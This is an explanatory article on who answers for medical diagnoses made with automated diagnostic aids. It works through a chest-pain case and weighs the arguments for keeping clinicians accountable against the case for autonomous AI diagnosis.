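# Human accountability for diagnosis when clinicians work with automated diagnostic aids

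## What a diagnosis is, what the aids do, and what it means to answer for it

Human accountability for diagnosis concerns who must explain a medical diagnosis to the people it affects, and who bears the consequences if it is badly made. For most of the history of medicine, doctors did both. Clinicians now share the work with automated diagnostic aids, software that takes in data about a patient and produces a finding, a warning, a list of possible diagnoses or a single diagnosis. On many tests these aids match or beat physicians. A clinician usually still signs the diagnosis and answers for it, but the use of aids has reopened debate about whether that should continue. The debate is hard to follow without knowing how a diagnosis is made, since most aids take over only part of the process.

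### How a diagnosis comes about

A diagnosis is an explanation of a patient's health problem. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes the cycle clinicians follow to reach one. They gather information by taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting colleagues, in whatever order suits the case. They interpret this information and form a working diagnosis, which is often a list of candidates (a "differential diagnosis"). They then decide whether they know enough, and if not, they repeat the cycle.

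The committee quotes the physician Jerome Kassirer, who called a diagnosis "a hypothesis about the nature of a patient's illness". Clinicians cannot be certain, so they have to decide when to act. That depends on how sure they are, how much good or harm treatment could do, and the risk of waiting to learn more. A dangerous condition that moves fast justifies acting with less certainty. A wrong diagnosis may therefore have been well made, as when a doctor names a condition on good grounds in the morning and corrects it by noon. Whoever answers for a diagnosis answers for the reasoning and timing as well as the condition named.

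Chest pain can take a patient through the whole cycle in a few hours. It accounts for about 7.8 million visits a year to US emergency departments, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cost Savings from Emergency Department Chest Pain Patient Evaluation*. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports that only 5.1% to 8.4% of these patients are having a heart attack.

Suppose a 62-year-old woman arrives with pressure in her chest and shortness of breath that began two hours earlier. An artery that feeds her heart muscle has closed, but nobody knows this yet.

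The doctor starts with the history: when the pain began, what it feels like, what illnesses the patient has had and what medicines she takes. All of this depends on her own account. An aid can interview her before the doctor does. The doctor then does a physical examination, which does not settle the diagnosis.

A nurse then records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors look for a rise in one stretch of the trace, the ST segment, because that pattern is the main trigger for emergency treatment to reopen an artery. This rule gives few false alarms but misses many closed arteries, including hers. An aid can read the same trace and warn of a blockage that the rule does not catch. The doctor also orders a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, though two hours in, the level may still look normal. Software can help interpret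 the result. The University of Edinburgh's *AI tool could improve heart attack diagnosis* describes one such algorithm, CoDE-ACS, which researchers tested on 10,286 patients in six countries.

The doctor now weighs the possibilities: a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta, acid reflux. Doctors had aids for this step before today's artificial intelligence. The HEART score, which dates from 2008, gives points for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, as *Predictive Performance of the HEART Score for Acute Coronary Syndrome* explains, and a doctor can add them up by hand. A newer aid may list candidate diagnoses. Doctors are more likely to miss a heart attack in women than in men, which the National Academies attribute partly to bias and partly to symptoms, such as shortness of breath, that differ from the textbook description.

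Finally the doctor names a working diagnosis, tells the patient how certain it is, and revises it as results come in. Hours may pass before a second troponin test comes back high and an angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries with dye in them, shows the blockage. *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* covers 24,511 patients with chest pain at five Swedish hospitals, of whom 467 had a closed artery. Only 5.4% of those 467 had an angiogram within the 90 minutes that guidelines allow. These were the harder cases, because ambulances had bypassed the emergency department with patients whose ECG was obvious. Aids can help most in these harder cases.

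### What the aids do

An ECG machine is also technology, but nobody proposes that it share the blame for a missed heart attack. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) explain that an ECG or an X-ray captures the patient's state and the physician does all the reasoning about it, whereas a decision aid combines the patient's data with medical knowledge to produce a conclusion, which a physician could adopt without further reasoning.

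The distinction is not sharp, because the HEART score also turns data into something close to a conclusion. But a doctor can retrace every step of the score, which is not true of most newer aids. Giorgetti and colleagues likewise hold that an aid that follows readable rules differs little from a risk chart, while one with opaque workings acts as an adviser who cannot give reasons.

Some aids mark a finding on an image or a trace, such as a possible cancer on a chest X-ray or something in a routine ECG that the doctor was not looking for. EchoNext, which NewYork-Presbyterian developed with Columbia University, searches ordinary ECGs for structural heart disease, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in June 2026 (NewYork-Presbyterian, 2026). Makers of such products often say that the finding is only one piece of evidence. *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension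 from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026) describes another ECG aid, which gives a yes-or-no result for high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Under its terms of use, it is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool, and clinicians should read each result alongside symptoms, history and other tests.

Other aids raise alarms meant to prompt immediate action. Queen of Hearts reads an ECG for signs of a closed artery, including signs that the ST rule leaves out. Its maker announced in *Powerful Medical Receives FDA De Novo Approval for PMcardio Queen of Hearts* (2026) that the FDA had authorised it for detecting heart attacks that need a cardiologist's urgent review. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* reports that among the Swedish patients it caught 52% of closed arteries, against 23% for the standard criteria, and that about half of its alarms were false. A doctor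 therefore still has to decide whether to act on an alarm, and the absence of one gives little reassurance. Alarms can also save time. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* cites a randomised trial in which ECG software shortened the wait between a patient's arrival and the reopening of the artery.

Listing possible diagnoses and interviewing the patient are separate jobs, but a single system can now do both. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults typed their answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before an urgent appointment. The software chose each question based on its current list of possible diagnoses and the information still missing. It then gave the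 patient a summary to correct and offered a tentative list of possible diagnoses. The clinician received the transcript, a summary and the list before the visit. A physician watched every chat by screen share, ready to stop it, but never had to.

Two features of this trial matter for accountability. Patients saw possible diagnoses before their own clinician had considered them. When a trainee doctor ran the visit, the transcript went to the trainee, not to the senior physician who oversaw the plan. The woman with chest pain could not have taken part, because the clinic enrolled only patients its staff had judged not to need emergency care.

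In all these examples, a clinician stands between the software and the treatment. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's new role as that of a reviewer and "final filter", who accepts, rejects or revises the software's output. A clinician is "in the loop" when they must approve the output before it affects the patient.

An autonomous system's diagnosis or prescription takes effect before any clinician has reviewed the case. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, give three conditions for autonomy: the system analyses a particular patient's data without a clinician's input at the time, it produces an output for someone to act on, and no human has to review that output before the action. Their example is CAD4TB, which reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania and other countries with few radiologists. A patient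 there may be sent for further tests, or sent home, on the software's reading alone. Further tests can catch a false alarm, but no check follows when the software misses a case. Brown and Yamoah rely on deployment guidance and earlier studies, so their evidence does not show how often clinics work this way.

By this definition, whether software is autonomous depends on how a hospital uses it as well as on the software itself. If a hospital let a Queen of Hearts alarm call the surgical team directly, the same program would become an autonomous system. This can also happen without anyone deciding on it, if staff are too busy to check the alarms.

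The software behind these jobs has changed. MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antibiotics in the 1970s, worked from rules that its builders wrote. Computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on an X-ray for a radiologist to look at again, reached breast screening in the late 1990s. Machine learning then replaced written rules with patterns that the software extracts from large sets of examples, which made its reasoning harder to follow. Language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, can also hold a conversation. AMIE runs on a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no extra medical training.

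### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the ECG software gives no alarm for the woman with the closed artery. The doctor sees nothing decisive in the trace, diagnoses acid reflux and sends her home. Two days later she returns with lasting heart damage. Who is responsible?

The word "responsibility" has several meanings, and most writers still distinguish them as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart did. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his distinctions into four senses: role, causal, moral and legal.

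Role responsibility is about who had which job. The doctor's job was to reach the diagnosis, the hospital's was to choose the software and staff the department, and the maker's was to test the product. The software had a task but no duties, because it is neither a legal person nor, on the usual view, a moral agent. Porter and colleagues consider a role fair if it is clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. *What's my role?* (2024) lists simpler ways for roles to fail, such as when a task belongs to nobody, to two parties, or to someone who hasn't been told about it. If the hospital expects the doctor to double-check the software, but the doctor is relying on the software to catch mistakes, nobody checks the diagnosis.

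Causal responsibility here means the share of the outcome that a person's own input determined, whoever was formally in charge. Porter and colleagues use a broader test, which counts anything as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Several parties usually pass that test, and it does not rank them, so asking about shares is more useful for a diagnosis. The software's share can differ greatly between two cases even if their medical records look identical. If the doctor had settled on reflux before glancing at the software, the missing alarm contributed almost nothing. If the doctor was about to call a cardiologist and didn't because no alarm came, the software's share was large.

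A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they helped cause it, could have acted otherwise, and were able to foresee the result. To be blamed for it, they must also have fallen short of a duty or of ordinary care for others. A doctor who is nominally in charge may not meet these conditions. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that installs a fast, accurate aid, reduces its physicians to checking the output, and then gives them more patients because checking is quick. A physician there could in principle overrule the software, but has hardly any time to find a reason to.

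Legal responsibility, or liability, concerns who must pay compensation for harm. In common-law countries, a patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence, and a manufacturer for a defective product, without being personally at fault. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* points to the employer as an exception, since a hospital can owe compensation for harm it did not itself contribute to.

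When a doctor worked alone, the four senses mostly applied to the same person. The doctor had the job, supplied the judgment, knew the grounds for it and could have judged differently, so it was obvious whom to blame or sue. There were exceptions, since laboratories mixed up samples and hospitals paid for the errors of their staff, but the judgment itself belonged to one person.

With an aid, part of the judgment comes from people who never met the patient. The doctor's role may stay the same while the doctor contributes less to the diagnosis and understands less about why the answer came out as it did. The doctor's liability need not shrink, because the nearest human is often the easiest to sue. Porter and colleagues report the worry that the clinician becomes a "liability sink" in law and a "moral crumple zone" for blame. They also describe the opposite abuse, in which a company uses the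 complexity of its own product to avoid responsibility. Still, a doctor who uses an aid can be responsible in all four senses, as would be the case if the software had sounded its alarm and the doctor had dismissed it without looking at the trace.

There are three main views on who should answer for a diagnosis made with an automated aid. The first is that the clinician who signs the diagnosis should answer for it, whatever software contributed. The second is that a system that is accurate enough should diagnose without a clinician's review, and its maker should answer for its mistakes. The third is that clinicians, hospitals and makers should each be responsible for what they control.

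## The case for keeping the clinician answerable

In October 2026 two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School, argued in a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that clinicians should remain accountable for the decisions they make with AI. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports their argument largely in their own words. They hold that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". In their view, clinicians really own that risk only if they still reason about the decision and have a stake in how it turns out.

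The condition makes this view more demanding than a rule that whoever signs a diagnosis must answer for it. A doctor who approves forty outputs an hour without thinking about them has the role and the liability, but does not own the decisions in Parsons and Rodman's sense. An opinion piece on the physicians' site KevinMD (2026) makes the same distinction between clicking "sign" and authoring a judgment. A hospital that wants its clinicians to answer for diagnoses therefore has to give them the time and information to reason about each one. Even then, it is an open question whether they catch an aid's mistakes.

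Parsons and Rodman grant that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and electronic records, and they expect it to improve. They base their case for keeping the clinician answerable on the need to choose the treatment, tests and follow-up that suit a particular patient after the diagnosis. They and other writers offer four arguments.

### Someone must answer to the patient

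- A patient harmed by a decision has a claim on someone to explain it and to bear consequences if it was badly made.
- Software cannot meet that claim.
- The clinician who handled the case can.
- So the clinician should answer for the decision.

Hardly anyone disputes that patients are entitled to have a person answer for their diagnosis. In *Not someone, but something*, Beger (2025) suggests that people still trust medicine despite its mistakes partly because they know a person answers for the decision. There is also little doubt that software cannot take on this role, since it cannot hold a licence, carry malpractice insurance or testify in court, as a KevinMD contributor points out.

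There is a fairly good reason to hold the clinician answerable rather than the company that makes the software, even though the company can buy insurance and send an engineer to testify. The maker of an ECG aid can tell a court how often its product misses a blocked artery among thousands of patients, but it cannot explain why a doctor sent one particular woman home, given how she looked, what she said and what else the doctor had considered. The doctor can explain that decision and can lose a licence over it.

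This reason weakens when the software did most of the analysis. Beger describes a "soft delegation" in which the aid steers the clinician's attention and narrows the options while the clinician still formally decides. A patient who then asks for an explanation may learn only that the software flagged something. Christopher Myers of the Carey Business School and his co-authors call this a "no-win" position for physicians, according to Medical Economics. Myers compares it to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it. The comparison only partly supports his point, since pilots do answer for flying aircraft they did not design. But pilots have instruments and training that help them notice when something is failing. A clinician without a comparable way to tell a good output from a bad one can still apologise and pay compensation, but cannot give the patient an explanation.

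### A person with something to lose decides differently

- People weigh their options more carefully when they will bear some of the cost of a bad outcome.
- Clinicians bear such a cost, and software does not.
- More careful weighing produces better decisions for patients.
- So a clinician should make the decision and answer for it.

Parsons and Rodman contrast a clinician who will have to answer for the result with "a system with nothing to lose". They also have in mind a gentler motive than fear of a lawsuit, since a clinician who expects to see the patient again will think about which choice would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

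Having more to lose can change how a clinician weighs options without improving the decision. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification and facing liability for a late cancer diagnosis if the tool was right. The needless biopsy would hurt the patient and the lawsuit would hurt the doctor, so a doctor with more to lose has more reason to order the biopsy.

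Fear of liability favours whatever is easiest to defend, so it can also push doctors away from an AI recommendation. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, warns that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation against the standard of care, with a bad result, has by definition violated that standard (reported in Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*).

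Hoping to keep a patient's trust is a better guide, because it gives the doctor a reason to care about what the patient cares about. This motive is probably strongest in general practice, where doctor and patient may know each other for decades. Radiologists rarely meet the people whose scans they read, and an emergency doctor who sends a woman home with suspected acid reflux does not expect to see her again. Yet reading images and sorting emergency patients are among the main uses of diagnostic aids. Researchers could test whether this motive improves decisions by comparing, on similar cases, clinicians who will follow the patient afterwards with clinicians who will not.

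### Good care often departs from the standard answer

- Guidelines rest on studies of particular populations, and many patients differ from the people in those studies.
- Good care for such patients sometimes means departing from the standard answer.
- Nobody can justify a departure by pointing to the guideline, so someone has to justify it by reference to the patient.
- The clinician knows the patient and is best placed to do this.

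Parsons and Rodman mention patients with several illnesses, difficult social circumstances, or goals that differ from what a trial measured. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write. Imagine an 88-year-old man with severe heart failure, whose chest X-ray shows a shadow that software rates as probable cancer. The usual next step is a biopsy, but he does not want cancer treatment whatever the result, and the procedure could collapse his lung. His doctor has good reasons to leave the shadow alone that the X-ray does not show.

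The argument shows that someone must answer for a departure from guidelines, but not that departures are usually wise. Doctors also depart from guidelines because they are tired, out of date or mistaken, and answering for the decision later does not undo the harm. Writing down the reasons at the time at least makes it easier to tell a considered departure from a slip.

The assumption that the clinician knows the patient best is also less certain than it used to be. In the Boston trial of AMIE, the software took the patient's history before the clinician walked in. Littrell reports that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has argued that AI can read a thousand-page record, while a doctor with six minutes for a visit cannot. But the authority to trade a longer life for a more comfortable one belongs to the patient, however much anyone else knows about the case. The clinician's role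 is to help the patient use that authority and to answer for the advice.

### Patients need a person they can question

- Patients need to be able to ask for reasons, dispute a decision and have it changed.
- This requires someone who can give reasons and has the power to act on an objection.
- Clinicians have both abilities, and software does not.
- So a clinician should stand behind the decision.

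The American College of Physicians (ACP), the largest US organisation of medical specialists, makes a similar argument in a position paper of August 2026. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the ACP argues that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate their values over time or form a therapeutic alliance with them.

Software that holds a conversation can already answer questions and revise its output, and AMIE gave patients a summary to correct. Such software usually cannot cancel an operation or order another scan, but only because hospitals and laws do not allow it, and those rules could change. One might then accept a right of appeal, in which software decides and any patient who disagrees can see a doctor.

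An appeal would help a patient who doubts a frightening diagnosis, but a patient whom the software wrongly reassures has no reason to appeal. When X-ray software misses tuberculosis, for example, patients go home believing they are well, so someone needs to check the result without being asked. This is a strong reason to have a clinician review a result before it takes effect, provided the clinician would notice the error.

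### How far the arguments reach diagnosis

These arguments fit treatment better than diagnosis. Whether an artery is closed does not depend on what the patient wants or on who would suffer from a mistake. If diagnosis only means finding out the facts, the most accurate party should do it, and the clinician's responsibility begins afterwards. Some defenders of physicians come close to accepting this. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that he did not think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine.

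He may have conceded too much, because diagnosis also involves choices that the facts do not settle. One is when to stop testing. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, M the harm of missing it, and T the harm of one more test, including discomfort, delay and false alarms. If the test would reliably find the disease, it is worth doing when p × M is greater than T. Software can estimate p, but M and T depend on how bad each outcome would be for this patient.

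Suppose two women with chest pain each have a 2% chance of a heart attack after the first round of tests. One considers a missed heart attack 100 times worse than a night in hospital for more tests. For her, staying is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%, so she should stay. The other looks after a disabled son whom nobody else can care for, so a night away would be much worse for her. She considers a missed heart attack only 30 times worse, which makes staying worthwhile only if the risk is above about 3.3%, so she should go home. Even if the software estimates both women's risk correctly, that estimate alone doesn't determine which of them to discharge.

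A working diagnosis of "reflux, safe to go home" contains a judgment about values, and somebody has to answer for it, though not always the clinician. An aid that gives a yes-or-no result has a built-in threshold that its maker or the hospital chose for all patients. A flag on a thyroid nodule, for example, reflects somebody's view of how many needless biopsies are worth accepting to find one cancer. A clinician can fairly answer for applying such a threshold to a particular patient only if the threshold was disclosed.

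Diagnoses also have effects outside medicine. Epilepsy can cost a lorry driver his job, a heart condition can prevent someone from getting life insurance, and a psychotic illness can help justify holding someone in hospital against their will. Someone who could lose their livelihood or liberty normally has a right to hear the reasons and contest them, however accurate the process was. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) includes a right for patients to dispute AI recommendations, and extends it to insurers' use of AI to decide on care, payment and coverage.

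Employers, insurers and courts can answer for the decisions they base on a diagnosis when the diagnosis is a plain fact, such as a broken leg. This works less well when the diagnosis is a matter of judgment, as with a single blackout that may or may not have been a seizure. A licensing authority will often rely on the doctor's opinion in such a case, so in practice the doctor decides whether the patient can drive. Having a stake in the outcome can then be a hazard, because a doctor who has known the driver for years may be tempted to call the blackout a faint, leaving other road users to bear the risk. The doctor owes them an explanation too.

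*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in a radiology journal, accepts autonomous software for low-risk, high-volume tasks, such as ChestLink's reporting of normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, but rejects it for high-stakes diagnosis. The arguments above suggest that the boundary should depend instead on how much a diagnosis involves judgment about values and how soon it can be checked. Spotting a closed artery is very high-stakes, but it involves little judgment about values, and an angiogram will soon show whether the diagnosis was right. The case for a clinician's judgment is stronger for the disputed blackout, even though it may pose no immediate threat to life.

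### What the professional bodies say

Medical organisations have mostly sided with Parsons and Rodman, with exceptions that their slogans tend to omit. The ACP said in *ACP Recommends AI Tech Should Augment Physician Decision-Making, Not Replace It* (2024) that AI should not replace physicians' decision-making, and its 2026 paper keeps that position. RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) quotes the paper as saying that the use of AI in medical decisions should "respect and promote — not replace — physician-independent clinical judgment".

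The ACP does allow some systems to act alone. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), these should be rare, make only simple, low-risk decisions and always let someone bring in a clinician. The ACP also asks that time saved by AI go to longer visits rather than more patients, which would help meet Parsons and Rodman's condition that clinicians keep reasoning. Its paper is a statement of ethics based on a narrative review of the literature, so it is weak evidence that physicians' judgment improves diagnoses.

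In a statement adopted in Porto in October 2025, the World Medical Association calls for a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review every AI output and have the final say. The association holds that final responsibility for diagnosis "must always lie with the physician", but it allows AI to perform specific, well-defined tasks independently under human accountability. It also wants legal liability to be shared among developers, physicians and healthcare organisations in proportion to their roles, "rather than defaulting to a single actor alone".

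These positions are compatible if "final responsibility" means role responsibility and not liability. Reviewing every output is harder to reconcile with letting software work independently. Perhaps the physician is meant to answer for the choice to delegate a task and not for each result, but the statement is unclear on this.

Clinicians make a similar distinction between authority and blame. Sermo's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up* reports a survey of 116 US clinicians, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who all answered within five hours on 30 July 2026. Nearly all (99%) agreed that physicians should have final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. When asked who should be accountable if AI medical advice harms a patient, only 27% chose physicians and 29% chose regulators. In answer to a separate question, about 89% said developers should share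 responsibility.

The survey question about developers concerned patients who follow AI-generated advice, which they may have got from a chatbot at home. A doctor can consistently refuse responsibility for that while accepting it for a diagnosis they approved, so the responses don't show that doctors want the power without the blame. The sample is also so small that, even if Sermo had drawn it at random, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. The difference between 27% and 29% could therefore easily be due to chance.

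Respondents' near-unanimous agreement on final authority is more informative, but it does not mean they want doctors to check everything. About 49% would let AI give recommendations directly to patients in low-risk or very specific circumstances, and another 9% would allow this in most situations.

### Whether this protects patients or a profession

Critics can fairly point out that doctors stand to gain a lot from a rule that doctors must decide. The World Medical Association says that the term "augmented intelligence" allows "more effective advocacy" for the profession. Its rule also reserves the final say for physicians, which goes further than the arguments for answerability support, because a nurse practitioner can also hold a licence, reason about a case, explain a decision and see the patient again. In a clinic without a doctor, requiring a physician's review may mean that nobody reads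 the X-ray.

Defenders can reply that an interested party may still be right, and that the other side has interested parties too. According to Littrell, an OpenAI executive said in September 2026 that it is malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI, speaking at a Washington health summit that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped sponsor. The next day the ACP, the AMA and four other physicians' groups objected to claims that AI is inherently better informed than doctors, saying that physicians "take responsibility for the care they provide". The *Annals* commentary is by Parsons, who reports no financial interest, and Rodman, who has done unrelated work for Google, the maker of AMIE.

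Doctors are also adopting the tools rather than keeping them out. More than 80% of the 1,692 physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI at work. Accountability is a burden too, and a profession that accepts its share of the blame has a better claim to the authority that goes with it. This reply would be more convincing if the professional bodies said what evidence would persuade them to accept a smaller role for doctors. The World Medical Association, for example, names no level of accuracy at which a tool could be used without a physician's review.

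Defenders of keeping the clinician answerable need to address the possibility that it may harm patients. If clinicians who review a good aid's diagnoses make those diagnoses less accurate on average, patients' health suffers for the sake of having someone to hold to account. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla, among others, argue that AI working alone is likely to outperform doctors who work with it.

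## The case for systems that diagnose alone

Emanuel and Khosla set out their argument in August 2026 in the medical journal *JAMA*. Their co-authors were Khosla's son Neal, who runs an AI health company, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania. The article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, is an opinion piece that draws on their review of studies published since January 2024. Its argument goes roughly like this:

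- On five cognitive tasks, AI already matches or beats physicians.
- Its lead will probably grow, because AI is improving fast while physicians who rely on it may lose skill.
- Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
- So on those tasks, AI working alone will soon give the best care.

This conclusion is about the quality of care and leaves open who should answer for mistakes. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel says that AI will inevitably make mistakes and that nobody has yet settled who will be responsible for them. The case for holding the maker responsible therefore needs another premise. A plausible one is that if no clinician reviews a diagnosis, no clinician could have corrected it, so it would be unfair to blame one. The maker, however, designed the system and decided when it was good enough to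 sell.

### The five tasks

The article cites at least one comparison between AI and physicians for each task. The table gives examples from three summaries of it: Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

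| Task | Comparison | AI | Physicians or usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting information | Favourable ratings for drawing out the complaint, 159 simulated patients (AMIE) | 97% | 50% |
| Listing possible diagnoses | Correct diagnosis ranked first, 377 complex cases (OpenAI's o3); physicians saw 302 of them | 60% | 15.9% |
| Choosing tests | Average cost per case, 56 difficult cases (early version of Microsoft's MAI-DxO) | $2,396 | $2,963 |
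| Prescribing by guidelines | Appropriate treatment, simulated patients (AMIE) | 90% | 37% |
| Managing chronic disease | Median time to the right insulin dose (voice assistant) | 15 days | over 56 days |

The conditions of some of these comparisons favoured the software. AMIE and the doctors interviewed actors by text chat, which suits a language model but is not how most doctors work. The physicians in the MAI-DxO test could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The insulin trial involved real patients, but they already had a diagnosis. It had only 16 patients in each group, according to a reader's comment on the oncologist Vinay Prasad's blog.

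Stronger evidence comes from a virtual urgent care service at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Software questioned patients by chat and recommended treatment before a physician saw them. Expert physicians later reviewed 461 visits and rated the software's recommendations optimal in 77.1%, compared with 67.1% for the treating physicians' decisions. Emanuel and Baker-Butler emphasize this study in a reply to the physician Robert Wachter, which he published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They point out that the software gathered its own information from real patients, and that the physicians did worse even though they had access to its recommendations.

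However, clinicians who have access to a recommendation do not necessarily read it. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* adds that most complaints were simple respiratory or urinary problems, and that the judges were not blinded. The software also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. A service that relied on it would still need clinicians for about a fifth of its patients, even after selecting for easy complaints.

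### Why a clinician's review might do harm

A doctor and a good aid together do not always do better than either alone. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, cited in *JAMA*, found that combining people and AI improved results on tasks where people alone had outperformed AI, but worsened them where AI alone had done better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone, and in one trial physicians using GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 by itself.

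The authors offer two explanations. Experts tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and relying on AI may erode the skills that checking requires. There is also a simple arithmetical reason why review gets harder to justify as software improves. Suppose the software is wrong in a fraction e of cases. The clinician catches a fraction c of its errors, but also wrongly overrules a fraction f of its correct answers. Review then makes diagnoses more accurate only if

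e × c > (1 − e) × f

If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and the clinician catches half of the errors, review reduces total errors as long as the clinician overrules fewer than about 5.6% of the correct answers. In Emanuel's example, the software is right 99.9% of the time. For review to help there, a clinician who still caught half of the errors would have to overrule fewer than about one correct answer in 2,000, which would be hard for anyone.

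The inequality weights every error equally, though. A reviewer who often orders an unnecessary troponin test but occasionally catches a heart attack could lower the accuracy score and still leave patients better off.

The paper also compares diagnosis to chess, where by 2017 computers playing alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while a diagnostic system depends on what patients and staff tell it. The paper makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and argues that the two work best together there. This exception is awkward for its case, because reading images is one of the few areas where autonomous systems are already in use.

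### The forecast for 2030

The article predicts that autonomous AI that outperforms physicians will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". This is a fairly cautious forecast of what AI will be able to do. Most of the studies the article reviews predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Newer models have replaced even GPT-4 and o3, which produced some of the article's most striking results.

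Advocates of autonomous diagnosis acknowledge gaps in the evidence. In a few recent studies, physicians matched or beat AI, for example on cases with atypical features, and AI still behaves unpredictably under some tests designed to make it fail. But the timing of autonomous diagnosis probably depends at least as much on institutions as on evidence. In the United States, insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and regulations are written for systems that a human supervises.

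Two of the authors stand to profit if the forecast comes true. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online primary care company whose chief executive is Neal Khosla. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a scathing commentary on the journal's decision to publish. Prasad replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend.

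Readers can check the studies the paper cites, so the conflict of interest matters most in the choice of what to leave out. The paper dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fairly good reason, but it would be more convincing from someone with nothing to gain.

### Microsoft's test of step-by-step diagnosis

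In October 2026 *Science* published a larger study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's "diagnostic orchestrator". The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the program has a language model simulate a panel of clinical experts working on a case together. It chooses what to ask about the patient's history and physical examination, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results come in. The researchers scored the final diagnosis and estimated the cost of the tests.

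Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, against 47% for physicians. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that the very hard set had 304 cases and that physicians without reference materials solved 22%.

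Letting physicians look things up made the comparison fairer than Microsoft's first version in 2025. The 21 doctors in that test worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues and solved 19.9% of the cases, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Even the fairer comparison has a weakness, because specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital, a point Park attributes to TechCrunch. The result on emergency cases matters more for everyday medicine, although an emergency doctor's main job is to work out who is in danger, which they can often do without the final diagnosis.

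### What simulated cases leave out

Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, said his team had moved away from multiple-choice tests because "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." MAI-DxO has to ask for its information, but a simulated case is still tidier than a patient, because an expert has already established the right answer and written up the clues that led to it. Real patients forget which tablets they take, old scans go missing, and some people who feel ill have no condition a doctor can name. An unnecessary test in a simulation adds to the estimated cost but cannot injure anyone or delay treatment.

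The reader who commented on Prasad's blog argues that whoever assembles such a case has already done part of the diagnostic work. If so, simulated cases also exaggerate the harm of human review. A physician who checks an accurate, complete case file has little to correct, but one who meets the patient may find that the file is wrong.

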